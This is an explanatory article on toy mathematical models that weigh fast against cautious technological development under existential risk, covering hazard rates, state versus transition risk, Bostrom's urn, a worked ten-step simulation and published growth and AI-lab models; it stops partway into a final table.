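# Toy models of fast versus cautious technological development under the risk of existential catastrophe

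## What these models compare

A toy model of technological development under existential risk uses a little mathematics or a short computer program to compare two policies. Under a go-fast policy, a civilisation spends little time on each step of development and accepts more risk per step. Under a safe-and-slow policy, it spends longer on each step to lower that risk. The modeller assigns a probability of catastrophe to each policy and a value to what the survivors get, then calculates which policy does better. These are toy models because they deliberately leave out almost everything, to isolate how a few assumptions produce a result. Some contain only one technology, one decision-maker and two or three numbers.

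These models weigh the advantages of developing technology quickly against the lower danger of each new step when development is cautious. Speed brings the benefits of technology sooner and shortens the world's exposure to existing dangers that better technology might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying artificial intelligence gives more time for safety work but also prolongs exposure to other risks. People who accept both effects can still favor opposite policies because they disagree about how large each effect is.

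The worry is much older than AI. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 blamed rapid progress for the crisis he saw coming. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to keep only the useful ones. People now try to quantify the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), that nobody can estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by trial and error, because humanity would not get another try after the first error. People therefore have to estimate probabilities from whatever evidence there is and calculate with those estimates.

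### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's examples of such a loss are a collapse that leaves people as foragers who can never rebuild, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. Toy models usually treat all of these as one event, after which nothing more adds to the score.

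The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk, H(T), is the hazard rate added up from the start to date T. The two fix the probability of surviving to date T:

S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

The exponential arises because the hazard reduces the remaining chance of survival by a small fraction in each short interval.

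*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) traces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year to the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. At that rate, cumulative risk over 100 years is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the survival probability is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. Over 1,000 years, the survival probability falls to 36.8%. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. After 2,000 years it is 2, and the survival probability is 13.5%.

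A constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain, but a hazard that falls quickly enough leaves a chance of surviving indefinitely. For example, using made-up figures, if the rate starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 95%. If the hazard declines only in proportion to 1/t, cumulative risk still grows without limit and catastrophe remains certain. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, borrows these tools from the statistics of human lifespans and concludes that an early cut in the hazard rate improves the outlook at any later date more than an equal cut made later.

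### State risk and transition risk

The formula allows any pattern of hazard over time, but the two that matter most here are state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, and transition risk, which comes from making a change. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Bostrom's term for transition risk is "step risk".

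A person with a weak blood vessel in the brain faces both kinds of risk. The vessel may burst in any year, which is a state risk. Surgery to repair it is a transition risk, because the danger comes with the operation and then passes. Suppose, for illustration, that the vessel has a 1% chance of bursting each year and the operation kills 3% of patients. The chance of a burst is about 9.6% over ten years of waiting and about 18% over twenty. The chance of dying from the operation is 3% whether the patient has it this year or in ten years.

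Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, because every year with missiles on alert is another chance for a war. The usual example of a transition risk is switching on the first superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human.

On Sandberg's graph of survival probability, a constant state risk appears as a smooth exponential decline and a transition risk as a sudden drop, which he treats as an impulse of hazard at one moment. To combine the two risks, you multiply their survival probabilities. If a century at 0.1% a year also contains one step with a 5% chance of catastrophe, survival is 0.905 × 0.95, or about 86%. That figure is the same whether the step comes in year 10 or year 90.

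Timing matters if either of two further conditions holds. The size of the drop may depend on when the step is taken, for instance because preparation shrinks it, which is a reason to wait. Or the step may lower the state risk that follows it, which is a reason to hurry. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) gives two examples where both conditions hold. One is a biological capability that would permanently reduce the danger of pandemics after briefly raising it. The other is a geoengineering project that would end the worst climate risks unless its operators botched the deployment. Most of the models in this field are about cases like these.

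Much of the dispute is therefore about which kind of risk is larger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, a big reason Bostrom dislikes fast progress in computer hardware is that he thinks the state risks before advanced AI are low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. The EA Forum entry argues more broadly that most existential risk must come from transitions, because human-made risks are by far the larger share of the total and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks, such as asteroids, tend to be state risks. The doubtful premise is that human-made risks tend to be transition risks. Nuclear weapons are human-made, but they remained dangerous after the first countries had built them. A widespread ability to engineer pathogens would also be a lasting danger. Someone who expects most new technologies to leave a state risk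 behind has little reason to accept the conclusion.

### Balls from an urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known picture of risk from invention. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

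Nick Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In fact a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nobody could have known before the physicists did the work whether nuclear explosions would be easy to set off.

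Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, no reliable body can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad. That is far short of an existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis. He considers it an open question whether the main hypothesis is true.

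The urn appeals to modellers because the risk depends on the number of draws, not the time between them. If each draw has a 1% chance of being black (again an invented figure), the probability of surviving fifty draws is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, whether they take fifty years or five hundred. In this simple version, a safe-and-slow policy only delays catastrophe unless it stops the drawing altogether.

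Bostrom's own text adds two points that change the comparison. Whether a ball is black depends on how the world is organised, so extra time could help if people used it to build better policing or international institutions. A draw may also open a period of vulnerability that lasts until somebody develops an affordable defence, which makes the draw the start of a state risk. Fast progress on defences would then be worth having. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) sets out to quantify the risk that the urn describes.

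### Where the models came from

The modelling began in growth economics, which studies how societies should trade consumption today against consumption later. In *Is sustainable growth optimal?*, Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995) added human extinction as a possible outcome to a standard model of optimal growth. They found conditions under which the best plan accepts slower growth to keep survival certain. These conditions depend on how developed the economy is at the start and on how strongly extra consumption raises utility. Philosophers approached the subject separately, through Bostrom's 2003 argument about what is lost by delaying technology, his 2014 distinction between state and step risks, and Ord's 2020 book. The economist Chad Jones published a "Russian roulette" model in 2016, in which each new development carries a chance of catastrophe, and a model of AI in 2024. By the time of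 Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which uses a growth model to argue that faster development often lowers long-run risk, economists and philosophers were freely citing each other's work.

### Five parts and three forms

Different as they look on the page, these models share a skeleton of five parts. Binder's is compact enough to show all of them.

| Part | What the modeller has to specify | Binder's choice |
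|---|---|---|
| Path of technology | What becomes possible, and when | Humanity can build a superintelligent system whenever it tries |
| Rule for risk | How the hazard depends on technology, time and effort | A constant background risk, plus a one-off deployment risk that shrinks exponentially with waiting |
| Policy choice | What the decision-maker controls | The date of deployment |
| End of the risky period | When the hazard drops to zero or close to it | A successful deployment |
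| Score | What counts as doing well | The probability that humanity realises its potential |

Background risk, in the second row, is the risk that continues while humanity holds a given technology back. The fourth row is easy to overlook but important, because if the hazard never falls towards zero, every policy eventually leads to catastrophe and the long-run chance of survival is zero under all of them. So the modeller needs to include a point, often called technological maturity, after which the danger is over or nearly over. *State space of x risk trajectories* includes two absorbing states, existential catastrophe and existential safety, which a civilisation can enter but never leave. Ord describes a similar structure when he compares the present to a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, with firmer ground at the far end. Most toy models simply assume that a safe state is possible.

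Once the five parts are specified, a modeller can derive an answer in several ways. Binder uses a closed formula. He writes the survival probability as a function of the deployment date and differentiates it. This gives the largest deployment risk worth taking in terms of two rates: the background risk per year and the speed at which waiting reduces the deployment risk. The best date is when the deployment risk has fallen to that level, so it also depends on how dangerous the system is at the start. Readers can see from the formula how the answer changes with each rate, without running a simulation, but the assumptions have to be simple enough for the algebra to work.

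A Monte Carlo simulation plays out a history year by year, drawing at random each year to determine whether a catastrophe strikes. It repeats this many thousands of times and averages the results. For the century at 0.1% a year, about 90,500 of 100,000 simulated histories should survive. The formula gives the same answer more easily here, but simulation is useful when the rules are too complicated to solve, as when the danger depends on earlier accidents in the same history. Sandberg describes such a case, in which random disasters strike a growing population. Some histories end early, while in many others the population grows until hardly any disaster is large enough to wipe it out. An average over all the histories doesn't show this split. The average is also only an estimate. With 1,000 histories instead of 100,000, the standard error of the survival probability in the example above is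 about 0.9 percentage points, which is large enough to obscure a half-point difference between two policies.

Both of these forms need only a single decision-maker, who picks a policy for the whole world. An agent-based simulation has several, such as companies or governments, each with its own aims and information and each reacting to the others. Their interaction determines the level of risk, which nobody chooses. Binder's formula suggests why this could matter. A government that cares mainly about its own survival may fear a nuclear war that humanity would survive but it would not. Such a government faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole does, so it will deploy a dangerous system earlier than would be best for everyone.

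## A two-policy simulation, step by step

In this simulation, a civilisation needs ten more steps of development to reach technological maturity, when the danger ends. Under the go-fast policy, each step takes 5 years and carries a 3% chance of existential catastrophe. Under the safe-and-slow policy, each step takes 20 years and carries a 1% chance. Both policies also carry a background risk of h per year until maturity, which takes 50 years to reach under the go-fast policy and 200 under the safe-and-slow policy.

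These figures, and all results calculated from them below, are illustrations, not estimates. For scale, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quotes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century. Each of the fast policy's ten steps carries about the same risk.

### One history, then many

A program can simulate one history of this civilisation by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each step. If the first is below 1 − e^(−h × years per step), which is the chance of a background catastrophe in that time, a background catastrophe occurs before the step is complete. If the second is below the risk of the step, the step itself causes a catastrophe.

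```
one_history(years_per_step, step_risk, h):
    repeat 10 times:
        if random() < 1 - exp(-h * years_per_step): return catastrophe
        if random() < step_risk: return catastrophe
    return maturity

survival_estimate(years_per_step, step_risk, h, runs):
    count = 0
    repeat runs times:
        if one_history(years_per_step, step_risk, h) is maturity:
            count = count + 1
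    return count / runs
```

You can run the first function on paper. With h at 0.1% a year, the background cut-off is about 0.005 for a fast step and 0.020 for a slow one. The cut-offs for the steps themselves are 0.03 and 0.01. Suppose both policies get the same random numbers:

| Step | Background number | Step number | Go-fast | Safe-and-slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.873 | Survives to year 5 | Survives to year 20 |
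| 2 | 0.091 | 0.655 | Survives to year 10 | Survives to year 40 |
| 3 | 0.730 | 0.018 | Catastrophe in year 15 | Survives to year 60 |
| 4 | 0.012 | not drawn | | Catastrophe between years 60 and 80 |

In the third step, the fast civilisation is destroyed but the slow one survives, because 0.018 lies between the two cut-offs. In the fourth step, the slow civilisation suffers a background catastrophe. The same number, 0.012, would not have led to a catastrophe with only five years of exposure.

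One history can't show which policy is better, so the second function reports the fraction of many histories that reach maturity.

### The exact answer and the break-even

In a model this simple, there is also an exact formula. To get through one step, the civilisation has to avoid a background catastrophe for the length of the step, with probability e^(−h × years per step). It then has to survive the step itself, with probability 1 − p. All the random numbers are independent, so the probabilities multiply. For N steps that take T years in total, the probability of reaching maturity is:

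S = (1 − p)^N × e^(−hT)

With the background risk h at 0.1%, the fast policy gives a survival probability of 0.97^10 × e^(−0.05) = 0.737 × 0.951, or 70.1%. The slow policy gives 0.99^10 × e^(−0.2) = 0.904 × 0.819, or 74.0%. If h doubles to 0.2%, the fast policy gives the higher survival probability.

| Background risk per year | Go-fast | Safe-and-slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
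| 0.136% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| 0.2% | 66.7% | 60.6% |

The slow policy loses more as h rises because it spends four times as long exposed to it. To find the break-even value, set the two survival probabilities equal. Write p_f and p_s for the fast and slow risk per step, and d_f and d_s for the years per step:

(1 − p_f)^N × e^(−h × N × d_f) = (1 − p_s)^N × e^(−h × N × d_s)

Taking logarithms and dividing both sides by N gives:

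h* = ln[(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_f)] / (d_s − d_f) = ln(0.99 / 0.97) / 15 ≈ 0.136% a year

For small risks, this is close to the difference in risk per step divided by the extra years, or 2% / 15 = 0.133%. Taking extra time is worthwhile if each extra year lowers the risk of the step, on average, by more than the annual background risk.

The number of steps, N, doesn't affect which policy is better, because the trade-off is the same at every step. The slow policy adds 15 years of exposure and lowers the step's own risk by 2 percentage points. N does affect how much the choice matters. With h at 0.1%, survival over one step is 97.0% under the slow policy and 96.5% under the fast one. Over a hundred steps, it is 5.0% and 2.9%.

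This cancellation requires the steps to be alike. Suppose that for five of the ten steps, the extra 15 years lower the risk only from 3% to 2.5%. The break-even value of h for those steps is then about 0.034% a year. With h at 0.1%, survival is more likely if those five steps are taken fast and the other five slowly. This mixed policy gives a survival probability of 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for going fast throughout and 68.6% for going slowly throughout. A model that compares only the two uniform policies therefore leaves out the best one.

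### Adding a prize and a discount rate

So far, the only thing that counts is whether the civilisation reaches maturity, not when. Now suppose that maturity brings a prize worth V, and that the modeller reduces the weight of later benefits at a discount rate of r a year. A prize that arrives after T years then has a weight of e^(−rT), and the expected score is:

V × (1 − p)^N × e^(−hT) × e^(−rT) = V × (1 − p)^N × e^(−(h + r)T)

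The discount rate r enters the formula exactly as the background risk h does. Each year of delay reduces the chance of getting the prize by a fraction h and the prize's weight by a fraction r, so the break-even of 0.136% applies to the sum h + r.

Even a small discount rate can change which policy scores higher. With background risk at 0.1% and a discount rate of 0.05%, which sum to 0.15%, the fast policy scores 0.684V and the slow one 0.670V, although the slow one still has the better chance of survival. At a discount rate of 1%, the fast policy scores 0.425V and the slow one 0.100V. Someone who discounts the prize at 1% a year would choose the fast policy here even if there were no background risk. Estimating survival can't determine which rate to use, if any, because that depends on how one values outcomes.

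The prize also leaves out the value of the years before maturity. A civilisation that dies in year 190 scores zero, the same as one that dies in year 3. With h at 0.1%, the slow civilisation lives for an average of about 174 years before it reaches maturity or meets a catastrophe, compared with about 43 for the fast one. If those years are worth something, the score should include them, along with the years of mature life that a successful fast civilisation has while the slow one is still developing.

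### Sampling error, and when to simulate

The simulation only estimates the survival probability, while the formula gives it exactly. With n runs, the standard error of an estimated survival probability S is √(S(1 − S)/n). For 1,000 runs with h at 0.1%, that is about 1.4 percentage points for each policy. The standard error of the gap between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.0 points here.

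| Runs per policy | True gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points | 0.63 points | 6.2 |

With 1,000 runs per policy, about one experiment in forty would put the wrong policy ahead, and with 10,000 this would practically never happen. Close to the break-even point, however, even 10,000 runs are too few. With h at 0.13%, the true gap is only 0.6 percentage points, and it takes about 43,000 runs per policy for the gap to reach two standard errors.

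An easy improvement is to give both policies the same random numbers, as in the example on paper. Some of the luck then affects both in the same way and cancels out of the comparison. With 1,000 runs, this raises the gap from 1.9 to about 2.6 standard errors.

The ten-step model doesn't need simulation, because the formula gives the exact answer in seconds. The modeller can sometimes calculate an exact answer even when earlier events change the later risks. For example, if the civilisation switches from fast to slow after its first near-miss, the modeller only has to keep track of whether a near-miss has happened. Simulation is worth the random error when there is too much to keep track of, as with a safety budget that grows and shrinks, technologies that affect one another, or several agents reacting to each other's moves.

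The formula is still useful for testing the code. With h set to zero, a correct program should put the fast policy's survival close to 73.7%. Coding errors have affected published work. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends Jones's 2024 model of AI, was corrected in August 2025 because its code for finding optimal pauses had settled on local optima, choices that are better only than similar ones. The corrected code found that in some cases the best policy did include a pause.

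### Changing one assumption at a time

The slow policy's advantage comes entirely from the lower risk of each step. Suppose the extra years don't reduce that risk, so a slow step has the same 3% chance of catastrophe as a fast one. The slow policy then has the same ten risky steps, plus 150 more years of background risk. With h at 0.1%, its survival probability falls from 74.0% to 60.4%, which is lower than the fast policy's. The break-even value of h is now zero, so any background risk makes the fast policy better.

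The slow policy can lose even if the extra time makes each step safer. With h at 0.1% a year, 15 extra years have to cut the risk of a step from 3% to below about 1.5% for the slow policy to win. With h at 0.2%, they have to cut it to below about 0.05%. Above 0.203%, the slow policy loses even if its steps are perfectly safe.

The fast policy's advantage depends on the assumption that maturity ends the background risk. If that risk instead continues at the same rate after maturity, both civilisations will have faced 200 years of it by year 200, when the slow one finishes its last step. They then differ only in the risk from the steps themselves, so the slow policy gives the better chance of survival at every value of h.

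| Assumptions | h = 0.1% | h = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Slow wins, 74.0% to 70.1% | Fast wins, 66.7% to 60.6% |
| Slower steps are no safer | Fast wins, 70.1% to 60.4% | Fast wins, 66.7% to 49.4% |
| Background risk continues after maturity (survival to year 200) | Slow wins, 74.0% to 60.4% | Slow wins, 60.6% to 49.4% |

The result in the last row depends on the date at which survival is checked. If a modeller instead checks whether each civilisation is still alive a century after its own maturity, the later risk multiplies both survival probabilities by the same factor, so the original ranking holds. But this compares a fast civilisation in year 150 with a slow one in year 300, so the slow one has to survive twice as long to count as a success.

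Maturity could also lower the background risk without ending it. If the rate falls from h to m, and we again compare the policies in year 200, the break-even of 0.136% applies to the fall, h − m. With h at 0.2%, the fast policy does better only if maturity brings the rate below about 0.064% a year.

Many people who worry about existential risk expect a much larger fall than that. An EA Forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* describes the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this view, humanity is in a period of elevated risk that will last less than 50 centuries, after which the risk will stay below 1% per century. A rate of 1% per century is about 0.01% a year, which would raise the break-even value of h only slightly, from 0.136% to 0.146%. Thorstad examines three arguments for the hypothesis and finds them unconvincing. If the risk after maturity is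 much higher than the hypothesis allows, there is less reason to hurry toward maturity.

The model also treats the steps as independent, so their order makes no difference. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's urn, questions this assumption. It assumes that maturity is stable and that only the path there may be dangerous, but it lets one technology change the risk of others, so some orders of invention are more dangerous than others. McAleese similarly argues that an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity get through other risky transitions.

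The order of the steps can have a large effect. Suppose one of the ten fast steps produces a technology that lowers the risk of every later step from 3% to 1%. With h at 0.1%, taking that step first gives a survival probability of 84.3%, compared with 70.1% if it comes last and has no later steps to protect. That difference of 14.2 percentage points is larger than the difference between the fast and slow policies, which is less than 4 points.

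### How published models differ

No published model appears to compare exactly these two policies. The closest is by the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier AI lab whose capability rises continuously from 0 to 1, where the toy model has ten separate steps. The lab faces a state hazard for every month it operates a model of a given capability and a step hazard for every unit of capability it gains. Before any safety research, its cumulative hazard is:

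H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is capability, t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability, and h and k are the state and step hazards at each level. The ten-step model has the same structure, but its first term is hT and its second is −N × ln(1 − p).

The important difference between the two models is how caution helps. In the ten-step model, a slower step is safer only because the modeller assigns it a lower p. In Gan's model, going slowly increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. A steady slowdown lowers the total only if the lab uses the extra time to build safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards at every later level.

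Gan's state hazard is also several hundred times higher, averaging about 0.46 a year compared with 0.1% in the ten-step example. It is based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which describes an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and Gan assigns half of that to the state hazard. In Gan's model the state hazard comes from the AI systems themselves and rises as they improve, while in the ten-step model it comes from everything else.

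Because of that rise, it matters when in the process a delay happens. Gan tests the case where safety research achieves nothing. If the lab then gives capability research only 7.7% of its computing power instead of the usual 50%, development takes 30 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. This matches the ten-step result for slower steps that are no safer.

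But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything from it. The early models are relatively safe, so waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk.

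The ten-step model can't produce this result, because its background risk is constant and a pause doesn't speed up later steps. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the step hazard per month rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing made each gain in capability more dangerous, the catch-up after a pause could add risk.

Like the ten-step model, Gan's main calculations leave out any danger after the final capability level. When Gan includes that danger, late delays do better, because safety knowledge gained near the end protects the whole period that follows. The lab's customers lose some AI services when development slows. Gan reports this loss, discounted at 3% a year, alongside the probability of catastrophe and does not combine the two into one score. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same two hazards to several labs racing each other.

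Other models have only some of these parts. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* replaces the ten steps with a single deployment date. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) modelled how faster AI progress would affect the risk of human extinction, using risk estimates from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and concluded that the effect was very unclear. In the ten-step model, the effect is also unclear whenever nobody can tell which side of the break-even the world is on.

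*A toy model for technological existential risk*, another forum post, estimates the risk of each draw from Bostrom's urn but does not compare policies. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not happened yet from the number of times it could have happened. The estimated chance of extinction in the next century is 1% if each year since the start of agriculture counts as one draw, 28.4% if only the last 250 years count, and 90% if draws are proportional to economic output since 1750. The ranking of the two policies does not depend on the number of steps, but only because p is fixed for each step. A modeller who has to estimate p from humanity's record so far first needs to decide what counts as a step.

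*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* comes close to suggesting the ten-step model. It lists possible extensions to the growth model in an early draft by Aschenbrenner, including a chance of catastrophe with each new technology and a constant natural hazard. The post describes the first as promising but is less favorable to the second, citing research that found natural risks to be negligible next to human-made ones. That finding is a problem for the go-fast policy if h covers only dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. To get h above 0.136% a year, defenders of the policy would almost certainly have to include human-made dangers such as nuclear war, and then argue that technological maturity would end those too.

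*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about fifty-fifty, and recommends treating faster science and safer technology as separate goals. In the ten-step model, that would mean looking for ways to lower p without adding years. A policy that took 5 years per step, with a 1% risk at each, would give a survival probability of 86.0% with h at 0.1%, well above that of either original policy. Whether such a policy exists depends on how much of the safety work cannot be sped up.

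## Whether risk comes from a technology level or from the act of developing

In the ten-step model, the background risk stays the same however much the civilisation has invented. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, which has no safety policy, the hazard rate h(A) depends only on the level of technology, A.

The technology level A covers everything the civilisation can do, including how well it can protect itself. At some level, for example, many people may be able to engineer pathogens, while doctors can also detect a new disease early and produce a vaccine quickly. The hazard h(A) is the net danger of living with all the capabilities at level A. In the model, technology advances without limit and passes through each level exactly once.

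### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

Because each level comes only once, you can add up cumulative risk over levels instead of over years. Mathematicians call this a change of variables:

H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A) × [1 / v(A)] dA

Here v(A) is the speed of development at level A, so 1/v(A) is the time spent per unit of technology. Speed does not affect the hazard rate at a given level, only how long the civilisation stays there. Moving faster through any range of levels therefore lowers the total hazard, as long as that total is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Bostrom made this point earlier, informally, in *Superintelligence*.

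Suppose a civilisation faces two risky technology levels, with hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and is safe after that. (These figures, and any others below without a source, are made up for illustration.) If it spends 50 years at each level, its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and its survival probability is about 74%. At double speed it spends 25 years at each, its cumulative risk is 0.15, and its survival probability is about 86%.

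For several decades, though, the faster civilisation is in more danger:

| Year | Survival so far, baseline speed | Survival so far, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| 70 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 86.1% |

The fast civilisation enters the second level in year 25, while the slow one is still at the first. By year 50 the fast civilisation has faced all its risk, while the slow one still has most of its risk ahead. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this pattern may create an illusion of risky growth, because people living through an acceleration see the hazard rate rise but not the later years of danger they have avoided.

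The time horizon therefore matters. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years, when discussions of AI usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. The reader noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. This is consistent with the model. Someone who cares only about surviving the next 50 years should prefer the slower path in the table, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

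Moving faster reduces risk most at the most dangerous technology levels. Spending ten fewer years at the first level lowers cumulative risk by 0.01, while spending ten fewer at the second lowers it by 0.05. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year. Skipping ten years of technological development lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, which raises a survival probability of 65% to only about 65.7%.

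A contributor to another forum thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspected that the argument fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. But a higher peak strengthens the argument if the civilisation has to cross it. With a hazard rate of 5% a year at the second level, the chance of survival is about 8% at baseline speed and 28% at double speed. The worry makes more sense if the civilisation could stay at the first level, where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. It would take 2,550 years there to accumulate as much risk as the whole crossing at baseline speed.

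The speed-up also has to last. If the civilisation gets second-level technology early, keeps it for ten years and then falls back to where it would have been, it spends those ten years at a risk of 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%. It still has to spend the full 50 years at the second level later, so cumulative risk rises by 0.04.

### Staying at a risky level for good

A civilisation that stops permanently at either level faces a constant hazard, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Its survival probability falls to one half after 693 years at the first level and after 139 years at the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well have been lower then, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnological dangers again. If such shocks recurred enough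 times, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable.

Catastrophe can be inevitable under stagnation and still be a long way off. In the two-level example, stopping at the first level gives a better chance of survival over the first 300 years than continuing at baseline speed. The argument against stagnation therefore depends on caring about what happens after that and on expecting stagnation to last that long. A 50-year freeze followed by normal development adds only 0.05 to cumulative risk.

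Trammell and Aschenbrenner model only human-made risks. For natural risks, they cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues of less than one in 870,000 a year. In the model, h(A) is always above zero, so no level of technology is perfectly safe. If one were, a civilisation that stopped there would survive indefinitely, because the model has no natural risks.

Cumulative risk can also be infinite without stagnation, if the hazard rate never falls or falls too slowly. Eventual catastrophe is then certain, and a temporary acceleration does not change this because it removes only a finite amount of risk from an infinite total.

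A permanent acceleration can sometimes reduce risk more. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05/A a year, where A is the technology level. If technology grows steadily, with A = 1 + t after t years, the hazard rate falls as 0.05/(1 + t) and cumulative risk is infinite. Doubling the steady speed doesn't help, because half of an infinite total is still infinite. But if development keeps getting faster, with A = (1 + t)², the hazard rate falls as 0.05/(1 + t)², so cumulative risk is 0.05 and the survival probability is about 95%.

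### When some protections can't be hurried

All of this assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much depends on this with a counterexample. They make the hazard rate the product of technology, A, and an index x of policies and protective tools, which improves with the calendar whatever happens to technology:

h = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k

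With k = 0.5, protection outpaces technology. The hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5) and cumulative risk is 2, so the probability of survival is 13.5%. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5) and cumulative risk is infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

The same problem can arise in the two-level example. Suppose the second level carries a hazard of 2% a year until the world agrees on a treaty, and 0.5% afterwards. Negotiating the treaty takes 50 years however fast technology moves. At baseline speed, the treaty is ready when the second level arrives, so the chance of survival is still 74%. At double speed, the civilisation spends all 25 of its years at the second level without a treaty, and the chance of survival is 59%. The slower path is safer whenever the hazard rate without the treaty is above 1.1% a year.

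People can also speed up some technologies and hold back others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* proposes flattening the curve of risk by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, and says that people worried about existential risk mostly do this already. Both approaches alter h(A), which the change of variables takes as given, so that argument doesn't count against either of them.

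### When the danger comes from developing

So far, all the danger has been state risk. To model transition risk, such as the danger of an experiment with a new virus, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development, v, raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

h = c × A^α × v^ζ

The constant c sets the overall scale, and α determines whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous to develop than earlier ones. Now multiply the speed by m. The hazard rate per year is m^ζ times as high, but the civilisation spends only 1/m as many years on the same developments. Transition risk is therefore multiplied by:

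m^ζ × (1/m) = m^(ζ − 1)

For example, suppose a risky experiment takes a year and adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. Two experiments in sequence add 0.02. If the civilisation runs both in the same year, they add 0.01 × 2^ζ, which is 0.014 when ζ is 0.5, 0.02 when ζ is 1 and 0.04 when ζ is 2.

When ζ is below 1, experiments are safer run together than in sequence. This could happen if much of the danger came from keeping a hazardous laboratory open, however many experiments it ran. When ζ is 1, each experiment's risk doesn't depend on what else is going on, as in Bostrom's urn and Jones's models of risky technology. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together, perhaps because they interact or because there are too few competent people to supervise them all.

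For a programme of development with a transition risk of 0.1 at baseline speed, the effects are:

| ζ | Transition risk at half speed | At baseline speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
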